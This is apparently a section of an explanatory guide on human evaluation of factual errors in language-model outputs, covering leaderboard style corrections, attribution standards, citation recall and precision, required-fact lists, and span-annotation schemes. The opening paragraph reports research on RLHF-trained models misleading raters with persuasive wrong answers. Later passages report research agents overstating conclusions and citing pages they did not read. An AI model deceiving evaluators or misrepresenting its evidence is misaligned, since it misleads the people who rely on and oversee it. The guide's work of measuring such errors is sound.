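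Wen's group replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that many developers truncate their training texts and that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to read it. This is a weak defence of the claim that standard training has this effect, but it describes quick human evaluation quite well, because a rater who skips the source also judges without the passage. The human results still hold. Experienced, motivated readers approved most of the wrong answers from a model that argued well.

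### Public leaderboards and corrections for style

The best-known ratings of chat assistants come from public websites. On *Chatbot Arena* (2024), now called Arena, a visitor types any question, gets answers from two models and votes for one before the site reveals the models' names. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength score and calculates its chance of beating another from the difference between their scores, much as Elo does.

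Models that write long, heavily formatted answers may win votes for that alone. In 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, began to estimate the effect of style alongside the strength of each model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of length × difference in length) + (effect of bold text × difference in bold text) + …

The first version covered length, headers, bold text and lists. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

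Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied corrections of this kind to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. When they considered formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. A model that won 55% of its votes with that much extra bold would win about 51% after the correction. When they also accounted for length and language, the figure for bold fell to 11%. Extra length raised the odds by 8%, and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 17%.

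The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48. Correcting the ranking did not bring it closer to tests of ability, although it should have if the raw votes mainly rewarded decoration. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation between the index and the ranking was 0.72 before correction, 0.70 after correction for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The small drop from the formatting correction could be chance.

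One explanation is that stronger models also organise their answers better, so the correction removes some of the credit they deserve along with any bias. Votes alone can't separate deserved credit from bias, because the formatting wasn't randomly assigned. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content the same.

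Even a perfect correction for style would not count the content errors that voters miss. If voters don't notice that a summary says 58,000 trips instead of 48,000, the mistake doesn't affect their votes, and no statistical adjustment of those votes can reveal it. The usual corrections also don't account for some of the wording that misled Hosking and colleagues' workers. For example, a model can state a false figure with complete confidence in one short sentence with no bold text.

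Developers can also tune their models to voters' tastes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Arena disputes how much this matters, saying that the advantage is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and fades as new votes come in. By the Elo formula, an 11-point advantage turns an even contest into a 51.6% win rate. Even a ranking that measured preference fairly would not show whether voters had noticed the errors.

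### What preference votes can show

One reasonable defense of preference ratings is that users know what they like. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings may make it easier to use. For a birthday message or a list of ideas, the user's satisfaction is almost all that matters. Preferences also differ between users in ways that a benchmark can't capture. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates from Arena votes that, among ten models, the best one for 53% of users was not the best one for the average user.

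Fradkin and colleagues' analysis also contains the best evidence that voters care about accuracy. They had an AI judge score the factual accuracy of every answer in 128,317 comparisons from 2024 and 2025 on a scale from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and style affected votes. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature. With style held equal, an answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 about 73% of the time. Length may also matter less than is commonly thought. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in human preference data, too weak for length alone to predict the choice.

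But most of the penalty for inaccuracy fell on very bad answers. A perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, and the estimates imply that it would beat one that scored 9 only about 53% of the time. By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one won 60% of the time. The AI judge's scores were uncertain, particularly in the middle of the scale, and noisy scores tend to make accuracy look less important than it is. Even so, voters seem to be much better at telling good answers from terrible ones than from slightly wrong ones, and comparisons between current models are mostly of the second kind.

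A high preference score can support the claim that people like a model's answers, and it suggests that the model is less likely to make gross and frequent errors. It doesn't measure how many false statements the answers contain, so two models with equal scores may have very different error rates, and a new version may score higher than the last without making fewer false statements. The score also can't show that a summary agrees with a source the raters never saw.

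People might also change their minds if they knew about the errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, workers who had searched for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't searched. Part of that link may arise because the same people made both judgments and kept them consistent. But a councillor who approved the Marsby summary without knowing about the 10,000 extra trips might not approve it again after reading the notice.

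## Deciding what counts as an error and what to check it against

Suppose another summary of the Marsby notice includes the sentence "The new secondary school has 900 pupils." The notice doesn't give the number of pupils, but the school's website lists it as 900. An annotator who compares the summary with the notice should mark the sentence as unsupported, while one who searches the web should pass it. If the instructions are only to "mark hallucinations", both annotators have followed them, but their disagreement will look like carelessness.

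Many evaluations don't specify what the annotators checked the output against. In the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, this was unclear in eleven papers. Most of the surveyed evaluations compared the output with the model's input, and seven papers used outside knowledge.

### The source, a knowledge base or the open web

Annotators usually check a summary against its source. They all have the same text and, given enough time, can determine whether a statement is in it. However, a summary can repeat an error in the source and still pass.

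A fixed knowledge base, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, suits questions that come without a document. Researchers can repeat the evaluation a year later against the same evidence. But any knowledge base has gaps. It probably wouldn't cover a new school in a small town, so annotators could neither confirm nor reject the sentence about the 900 pupils.

The open web has fewer gaps, but two annotators may find different pages, and pages change. Annotators need to save the passage they relied on and note the date. The date also matters because a claim can become true or false while the evidence stays the same. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was true when they wrote it but would have been false in 2010.

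The right reference depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A council that wants accurate summaries of its own notices should check the summaries against the notices. A company whose assistant answers health questions needs to know whether the answers are true. Long reports with citations often need both kinds of check. *ReportBench* (2025) compares cited statements with the cited pages and checks whether uncited statements are true. In *CompareDR* (2026), an AI judge decides separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. For example, a report might give the correct number of pupils but cite the council's notice, which doesn't support it. With a single verdict, the evaluator could not distinguish this citation error from a false claim.

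### Claims that nobody can check

Some claims concern a private meeting, a report behind a paywall or a page that no longer loads. *CompareDR* instructs the judge not to count failure to obtain a source as a contradiction, and provides a separate label for insufficient material. Human annotators need the same option, or they will guess.

How the evaluator counts these claims can decide which system wins. Suppose annotators judge 40 claims from each of two systems:

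| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30 | 32 |
| Contradicted | 4 | 6 |
| Impossible to check | 6 | 2 |
| Error rate if uncheckable claims count as errors | 25% | 20% |
| Error rate if the evaluator drops them | 12% | 16% |

System B looks better by the first method and System A by the second. Dropping untraceable claims rewards a system for making them. Counting them as errors can penalise a system because the evaluator lacks a subscription to the source. Publishing all three counts is safer, because readers can then calculate either rate.

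When the reference is a supplied source, a claim that does not appear in it is unsupported. "Impossible to check" should cover only cases where the annotator can't open or understand the source. Rashkin and colleagues let annotators flag such items, for instance when the source required expert knowledge or the text had not displayed properly. They left flagged items out of the scores and reported the percentage flagged, which was 8.5% for one dialogue system.

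### Attribution as a standard

Rashkin and colleagues call their standard **Attributable to Identified Sources** (AIS). It tests whether a stated source supports a text and leaves aside whether the source is right. A sentence meets the standard if:

- the system provides the source, or the relevant part of it, along with the sentence;
- a reader can understand the sentence from the text or conversation that comes before it;
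- its meaning in that context amounts to a statement that could stand on its own;
- an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the source, …" followed by that statement is accurate.

An annotator cannot check the answer "He was 25 years old" without context. After a question about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the annotator can compare that with a page giving his date of birth and the album's release date. In the same conversation, the annotator would reject the answer "the band was The Beatles" without checking a source, because it is unclear which band the system means.

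The annotators therefore first read the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decided whether they could understand all of the output. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first. People tend to be forgiving readers, and they can use a source to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out.

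Splitting the judgment into two questions means evaluators must also choose which outputs to count in the score. The researchers calculated the attribution score only from outputs that had passed the first question, whether annotators could understand them. A small version of the language model T5, prompted but not trained for the task, scored 82.6% for attribution, close to the 87.9% of a trained version. But annotators could understand only 43% of the prompted model's answers, compared with 99% of the trained model's. Of all answers, about 36% of the prompted model's passed both questions, compared with 87% of the trained model's.

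A text can fail the attribution standard and still be true. Annotators judged 200 news summaries written by journalists, and of those they could understand, only 54.1% were fully attributable to the article. A system that copied sentences from the article scored 99.4%. A journalist may know things that the article leaves out, and a summary that includes them fails the standard even if they are true.

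The annotators also agreed with the researchers more about support than about clarity. Two of the researchers judged 50 of the summaries and compared their joint answers with the annotators'. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for whether the article supported the summary, but −0.04 for whether the summary was understandable, which is no better than chance. The annotators were more lenient about vague wording. An evaluator who uses the clarity question to filter outputs should write examples of what counts as unclear.

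### How far an inference may go

Few summaries repeat their source word for word, so annotators need to know which inferences to accept. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to accept only what they could infer directly from the source, but this rule leaves hard cases. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the annotator must judge the statement that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

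Most evaluators would accept "Trips rose by 20%" when the Marsby notice gives 40,000 and 48,000, and "The town has thirteen bus routes" when it mentions two school routes and the "other eleven". "Free travel led young people to make 8,000 more trips" uses a correct figure but adds a cause, and the notice suggests a different one. A workable rule would be to accept arithmetic and plain rewording, and reject causes, motives and predictions that the source doesn't state. The instructions should also specify what background knowledge annotators may use.

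Evaluators also need to decide whether correct statements can combine into an error. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each news summary as a whole because two phrases can each agree with the article but together give a false account, for example by changing the order of events. Under their instructions, misleading wording and missing context are also failures. By that rule, "With ridership up since travel became free" in the original Marsby summary would fail even though ridership did go up.

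### Citation recall and citation precision

When a text cites several pages, an evaluator can ask how much of the text has adequate support and how many of the citations are any good. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined a score for each:

**citation recall** = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that make a claim about the world

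**citation precision** = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose a search assistant gives this answer about Marsby:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s made 48,000 trips, up from 40,000 a year earlier. | Council notice | Full |
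| The scheme cost £210,000, and the new school has 900 pupils. | Council notice, school website | Half from each page, full together |
| The scheme reduced traffic outside the town's schools. | Council notice, news story about parking fees | None |
| The council will decide in November whether to continue. | None | None |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as supporting, so precision is 60%. The last sentence is true but still lowers recall, because a reader has no page to check it against.

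If the assistant had left out the school's website, both scores would have fallen to 25%. The second sentence would not have been fully supported, so its citation of the notice would not have counted, even though the notice does give the cost. For simplicity, Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, though they acknowledged that a sentence can contain several claims.

The same citations can score differently under different rules. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), an AI judge compares each claim with each of its sources separately, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If the second sentence counted as one claim, both of its citations would score 0, although together they fully support it.

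Liu and colleagues used their measures to test four search assistants in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They asked each one 1,450 questions, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four Mechanical Turk workers made all the judgments, after reading the guidelines, judging five sample answers and receiving personal feedback.

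The workers rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5, then judged whether the citations supported each sentence, and then each citation separately. For a verdict of full or partial support, they had to paste in the supporting sentences from the cited page. Even an obvious statement such as "The Pope is Catholic" required a citation, but questions to the user and the assistant's remarks about itself did not. Workers spent about four minutes on an answer with citations and were paid $1 for it. A single worker judged each answer, except in a sample of 250 that three workers judged. Any two of those three agreed at least 82% of the time on every question.

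On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%.

| Assistant | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The assistant with the worst citations received the highest score for usefulness. The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, but with only four assistants, this is weak evidence of a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistants with accurate citations copied closely from web pages, whether or not the pages answered the question. For example, when asked what drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. NeevaAI declined to answer almost 23% of the questions, which makes its scores hard to compare with the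 others'.

These figures describe products from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The definitions are still useful, but they don't measure whether an answer is true. An answer that accurately cites an unreliable website for every sentence would score 100% on both.

### What the output leaves out

An answer can also score 100% on both measures while omitting the most important fact in its sources, because both assess only what the system wrote. For example, a summary that never mentions ridership would not lose points for the omission.

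One remedy is a list of required facts. Before seeing any output, someone who knows what the summary is for writes down what it has to contain. A list for the Marsby notice might be:

- Under-18s travelled free for six months.
- They made 48,000 trips, up from 40,000.
- The whole increase came on two routes to a new school, and trips fell elsewhere.
- The scheme cost £210,000.
- The council will decide in November whether to continue.

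The original summary gets three of these right, gets the number of trips wrong and leaves out the routes, so its recall of required facts is 60%. Annotators should record wrong and missing facts separately, because a summary with a wrong figure still covers the topic, and anyone who counts topics instead of facts could give it credit. The list should also mark which facts are essential, since a summary with every fact except the routes would score 80% and could still mislead a councillor.

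Experts should write the items precisely enough for other people to apply. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, aimed for scoring guides that a professional in the same field could apply correctly without knowing the narrow topic. Writing such items takes time. *ResearchRubrics*, a set of tests for AI research agents, has more than 2,500 expert-written criteria, and the whole project took over 2,800 hours of human labour. Leading agents met fewer than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed context implied by the request or reasoned poorly about what they had found.

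A list of facts reflects its writer's judgment. Two people would probably choose mostly the same facts for a six-sentence notice, but they might choose differently for an open question such as whether a town should offer free bus travel. A report on that question could then lose marks for a reasonable choice of emphasis.

### How serious an error has to be

The number of errors also depends on how serious an error must be to count. It helps to define severity by how an error could harm the reader, and to record it separately from error type. A contradiction about the name of a bus stop may be harmless, while an omission could change a council's decision. Some annotation schemes turn severity levels into numerical weights, but even a simple cutoff can greatly change the error count.

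Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence allows. One AI agent searched a report's cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The measured error rate depends on which score counts as an error. On one set of research questions, about 60% of the conclusions from Claude Sonnet 5 with web search scored 3 or more, which the researchers call material overstatement, but only 6% scored 4 or more, which they call severe.

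The AI judge scored every conclusion, and two people scored 73 of them as a check. The two people gave the same score 58% of the time and scores within one point 96% of the time. One of them agreed on only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more. People can evidently apply a scale like this roughly, but many conclusions near the cutoff could fall on either side.

### Long research reports

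AI research agents search for documents and write reports that may contain hundreds of claims. Checking only that the cited documents exist can miss many citation errors. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), only about 0.7% of 4,863 references in answers to biomedical questions were invented, but according to an AI judge, 15.9% of the real references did not support the claims attached to them. Non-experts who checked a small sample found fewer bad citations and agreed with the judge only weakly to moderately (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51), so the exact rate is uncertain.

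Agents may make such errors partly because they cite pages they have barely read. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied on short extracts from search results for the rest.

The instructions should require annotators to check what a number measures as well as whether its value appears in the source. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), people labeled samples of numerical claims from papers written by AI agents. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. An annotator who searched for "1.57" would have found it and might have accepted the claim.

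*Thomson* notes that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, so its automated check applies that citation to later mentions of the claim. Human evaluators need a similar rule. Otherwise, a report will score lower on citation recall for repeating a well-supported figure in its conclusion without citing it again.

Many evaluations of deep research reports use a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the report covers the main points and is well reasoned. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduced ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures unsupported content, claims attributed to the wrong source, citation quality and the share of necessary facts that the report includes. Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims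 while their rubric scores remained stable.

Wu then replaced only the component that writes the final report in three existing systems. Unsupported content fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the share of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, but overall report quality stayed largely the same. This can easily happen when the quality criteria are broad. For example, a Marsby report could meet the criterion "discusses the change in ridership" whether it gave 48,000 trips or 58,000. Wu's main figures don't separate human judgments from a model's, so they are better evidence that scores for factual content and overall quality can diverge than of how many errors a careful person would find.

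Checking every claim against its citation does not show whether the cited source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no benchmark that follows a claim to its citation and the cited passage and then also checks the source's reliability. Evaluators who need to know whether a report is true have to check the sources as well, for example by having an expert in the field approve them before annotators begin.

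## Marking the errors in the text

In span annotation, annotators see the output next to its source, or with links to other evidence, and highlight and label each error they find. In many protocols, they also add a correction, a reason or a severity level. For the Marsby summary, an annotator might highlight "58,000", choose "incorrect number" and write "should be 48,000, see the notice's second sentence".

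Unlike a rating, a mark like this requires the annotator to find the real figure, and a second person can check it in seconds. But this safeguard covers only what annotators mark. An annotator who marks nothing because they never opened the notice submits the same unmarked page as one who checked every word of a correct text.

### Basketball reports checked against game records

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, set out a complete procedure and tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems had written from tables of game statistics. Annotators marked anything untrue, using a basketball statistics website as their main reference. They accepted true statements even if the system's input didn't contain them, so the protocol measures factuality rather than faithfulness to the input.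 Thomson and Reiter thought this was closer to what readers want. It is also easier for annotators who know the sport, because they don't have to check whether each fact they recognise was in the input.

Some of the first Mechanical Turk workers spent little time on the task and returned poor annotations or none. The researchers then required a US bachelor's degree and "Masters" status, which Amazon gives to workers it considers reliable, and set a test in which applicants had to find at least 14 of the 20 known errors in a report. They did not require a higher score because some errors, such as whether a team "dominated", are partly a matter of opinion. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The other three marked all 21 reports.

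Each annotator highlighted errors in a Word document and listed each error's category and a correction below the text. Annotating a report took 20 to 25 minutes and paid $8, or about $20 an hour. With Amazon's 20% fee, three annotators cost $28.80 per report, and each report also took about half an hour of a researcher's time. Using five annotators instead of three raised the cost but made little difference.

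The three annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report.

| Category | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | A team's record given as 5–2 instead of 5–0 | 184 |
| Incorrect name | "Monday" for a game played on Wednesday | 105 |
| Incorrect word | "Out-scored", of a team that was behind | 80 |
| Context error | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", in a passage about the team he played against | 19 |
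| Not checkable | A player's scoring average at that point in the season | 6 |
| Other | Any other mistake, as a last resort | 3 |
| No majority for one category | | 21 |

The categories are simple because some annotators in the pilot struggled with more technical ones, such as "incorrect referring expression". A context error is a statement that is literally true but leads the reader to a false conclusion, like the last sentence of the Marsby summary.

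These counts describe systems from 2017 to 2020 and are a poor guide to current models. But they showed that one automatic measure was weak. It detected only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors that the annotators had found, even though earlier papers had reported accuracy scores above 90% on it.

### Merging several people's marks

A researcher combined the three sets of marks into one list and kept each error that at least two annotators had found. Small differences in the highlighted words, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics", didn't matter. If one annotator had broken a rule, for example by labelling a wrong weekday as an incorrect word instead of an incorrect name, the researcher followed the rule.

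Annotations of some sentences are harder to merge because the errors can be marked in more than one way. Suppose a report says that Lou Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds. He actually had 14 points and 1 rebound, and another player, Solomon Hill, had 30 and 6. One annotator may mark both numbers and another may mark only the name. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to use as few marks as possible, so marking only the name is correct.

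That rule is hard to apply to a badly garbled sentence. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, describe one about "Dwyane Dragic", who did not play in the game. One annotator read the name as Goran Dragić and made seven marks. Another read it as Lou Williams and made nine. Both saw that the sentence was wrong, but a program comparing their highlighted words would find little agreement. In such cases, the person merging the marks records the simplest version and notes how many annotators found the underlying problem.

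The majority rule guards against false alarms, but it also discards real errors that only one annotator noticed. In the 2020 study, 397 errors had a majority category. The third annotator had marked nothing for 103 of them, and when Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases, they concluded that the annotator had usually missed a real error. Since individual annotators miss errors this often, two of the three will sometimes miss the same one.

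The 2023 study tested this on a larger set of 90 reports. Four people, including the three original annotators, reviewed every mark on which the annotators had not fully agreed. They accepted at least 92% of each annotator's marks. The published counts imply that at least three quarters of the marks that nobody else had made in the same form were valid. Some of these were for errors that the others had also found but marked differently, and the reviewers were mostly judging their own group's work. Even so, an evaluator who discards lone marks will probably lose more real errors than false alarms. Requiring all three annotators to agree would lose even more real errors, since only 61% of the errors on the final list had been found by all three.

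The money may be better spent on having a second person review marks that only one annotator made than on putting those marks to a vote. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a version of this for translation, in which an annotator reviews and corrects an existing set of marks. The second pass improved the ratings even though the annotators were already experts.

### Does a second round give the same count?

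The same three annotators marked the 90 reports in three rounds in 2020 and 2021, with new reports from the same three systems each time. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) compares the results of these rounds. The table shows the average number of errors per report.

| | Round 1 (21 reports) | Round 2 (39 reports) | Round 3 (30 reports) |
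|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 19.6 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Conditional copy system | 21.6 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| Document plan system | 21.9 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 15.4 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| Context errors, all systems | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Not checkable, all systems | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The ranking of the systems changed between rounds, though the overall average barely did. The document plan system had the most errors in the first round and the fewest in the second. Each system had only 7 to 13 reports per round, so one very bad report could shift its average, and a few reports had 50 errors or more. The systems also wrote about different games, which weakens any comparison between them. The rarer categories varied most. "Not checkable" marks may have risen partly because the researchers clarified the instructions between rounds.

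An evaluator can therefore trust the total from a design like this more than a breakdown by system or category. The same annotators worked throughout, so the study can't show whether a different team would have found 20 errors per report.

### What lay readers mark when they can't look anything up

Basketball reports have a public record to check against. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, wanted a scheme for open-ended prose, in which a model continues a news article from its first sentence. They started without a fixed list of labels and refined one over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowdworkers marked 60 paragraphs. The resulting scheme, Scarecrow, has ten categories in three groups:

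- **Language errors:** grammar and usage, off-prompt (unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicting it), redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent.
- **Factual errors:** bad math, encyclopedic (a fact the reader knows to be wrong), commonsense.
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon, needs Google (a claim the reader would have to look up).

Workers received $40 for a long training exercise and needed 90 points out of 100 to pass. Those who passed earned $3.50 per paragraph. For each problem, they highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose one category, rated the severity from 1 to 3 and explained what was wrong. Nearly every paragraph went to ten workers, because the pilots had shown that any one worker was fairly unlikely to notice a given error. In total, workers made 41,862 marks on about 1,300 paragraphs.

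To see what individual workers noticed, the researchers compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. The first column of figures gives the share of the others' marked words that the worker also marked. The second gives the share of the worker's marked words that at least one other worker had marked in the same category.

| Category | Also marked by one worker | Backed by another worker |
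|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 35% | 88% |
| Off-prompt | 31% | 88% |
| Needs Google | 20% | 78% |
| Incoherent | 15% | 69% |
| Bad math | 14% | 72% |
| Self-contradiction | 9% | 51% |
| Encyclopedic | 3% | 22% |
| Commonsense | 2% | 17% |

Workers were best at noticing repetition and changes of subject, which a reader can see from the text alone. They rarely marked the same false facts. The first column understates their skill because some of the other nine people's marks were mistaken, but that applies to every category.

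Workers were also told not to look up anything they had labelled "needs Google". In a sample of GPT-3's paragraphs, about 38% of all marks had this label and about 1% were encyclopedic errors. Under these rules, a wrong figure such as "58,000 trips" would get the same "needs Google" mark as the correct one. Scarecrow is useful for finding where readers have trouble and can show which claims need checking, but its counts don't measure factual accuracy.

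Annotators also raised many false alarms on good text. With its best settings, GPT-3 seemed to make no more errors than journalists did. One of the researchers examined 160 of the marks, and the group estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% on the journalists' text. This estimate relies on one person's careful reading, but if it is roughly right, mistaken marks made GPT-3 and the journalists look equal, and anyone who evaluates a strong model needs to verify marks before counting them.

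### Experts marking long answers

Marking some errors requires knowledge of the subject. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited three people with relevant degrees in each of seven fields, from physics to law, to build the HaluQuestQA dataset. For each of 698 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the experts saw the most popular Reddit answer and one from GPT-4. The answers averaged about 100 words.

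The experts highlighted five kinds of problems: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, incomplete explanations, and unhelpful examples or links. They had to justify each mark. One expert highlighted the statement that uranium is a fairly rare element and cited the World Nuclear Association to show that it isn't. A lay reader without access to a search engine would probably have missed the error.

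In all, the experts made about 1,800 marks. Both kinds of answer did well on factual accuracy and relevance, and worse on completeness and references. Sachdeva and colleagues calculated most of these scores as:

score = 1 − (sentences with an error / all sentences)

The formula counts a sentence with one wrong digit the same as a sentence that is wrong throughout. About 35% of the marks covered only a phrase, so the score loses some of the detail the experts recorded.

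Omissions are hard to mark because annotators can't highlight words that aren't there. The HaluQuestQA experts marked the sentence that should have said more, or sometimes the whole answer. Thomson and Reiter's protocol doesn't count omissions, since no 300-word report can include every statistic from a game. For a summary that people will act on, marking works better alongside a list of required facts.

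The experts didn't reliably agree on which answer was better. On a subset of about 15% of the questions, Krippendorff's alpha for their overall preference was 0.59 in law but 0.01 in physics. When two experts disagree, a reader can at least examine what each of them marked.

### Turning marks into a score

Comparing systems usually requires a number, and a plain count treats a misplaced comma like a false dose of medicine. Translation researchers therefore weight errors by severity. The most common framework, **Multidimensional Quality Metrics** (MQM), provides a hierarchy of error categories that evaluators can adapt. In the version by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. The weights are:

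- 5 points for a major error;
- 1 point for a minor error, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation;
- 25 points for a segment too garbled to mark;
- nothing for a purely subjective objection.

The segment's score is the average of its annotators' totals, and lower is better. Suppose three people apply these weights to the Marsby summary, treating it as one segment. Ana reads the notice closely, Ben checks the figures and the traffic claim, and Cal never opens the notice.

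| Error | Points | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "have" (minor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "58,000" (major) | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| The traffic sentence (major) | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| "With ridership up since travel became free" (major) | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 11 | 1 |

Averaging the three totals gives 9.3. Keeping the errors that at least two people marked gives 11. If someone checks the error that only Ana marked against the notice and accepts it, the score is 16. The text is the same in each case, so a published score means little unless the evaluators explain how they combined the marks.

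The weights are also a choice. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and picked 5 based on the balance it gave between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems, not on harm to readers. With these weights, six clumsy phrases count for more than one false figure, which may be reasonable for a translation agency but not for a council. An evaluator interested in content can report content and fluency errors separately. In Ana's marking, the Marsby summary has 15 points for content and 1 for fluency.

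Longer texts also accumulate more points. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Error Span Annotation* that repeating a passage and its translation would double the penalty without changing the quality. Dividing the points by the text's length helps correct for this. The Marsby summary has 51 words, so Ana's 16 points come to about 31 per 100 words.

Kocmi and colleagues instead proposed **Error Span Annotation** (ESA), in which annotators mark each error as major or minor without choosing a category, and use a special tag for omissions. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view. Marking the errors first should make it harder for annotators to overlook them when they choose a score.

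The researchers tested this on English-to-German output from 12 translation systems and one set of human translations, using an earlier high-quality MQM evaluation as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each matched the standard on which of two systems was better in 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs. The ESA annotators were translators and bilingual speakers. Annotators trained in MQM can cost twice as much and are hard to find for some languages.

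But the final score in ESA is still a rating. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparisons between systems rely on that score and don't directly use the marked errors. An annotator could mark "58,000" as a major error and still give the Marsby summary 85 because it reads well. In Kocmi and colleagues' test, the overall scores reproduced the standard ranking better than the marks alone did, so the scores evidently contain useful information. For content errors, though, other people can verify the marks but not the scores, so evaluators should publish both.

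### Disagreement over marks

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* reports how closely annotators agreed when using a current protocol. Three annotators marked errors in 240 short texts that four systems had generated from data such as weather forecasts, phone specifications and ice hockey results. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at three levels of detail.

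| What the annotators had to agree on | All errors | Incorrect fact | Not checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| How many errors a text has | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| How many errors a system makes on average | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.07 |

Some disagreement over which words to mark is harmless. One annotator may highlight "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh" for the same mistake about a battery. Rules about where marks begin and end reduce this disagreement, as does counting overlapping marks as a match. It mostly disappears when evaluators count errors instead of comparing words. Severity also affects agreement, and in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, people agreed less about minor errors than major ones.

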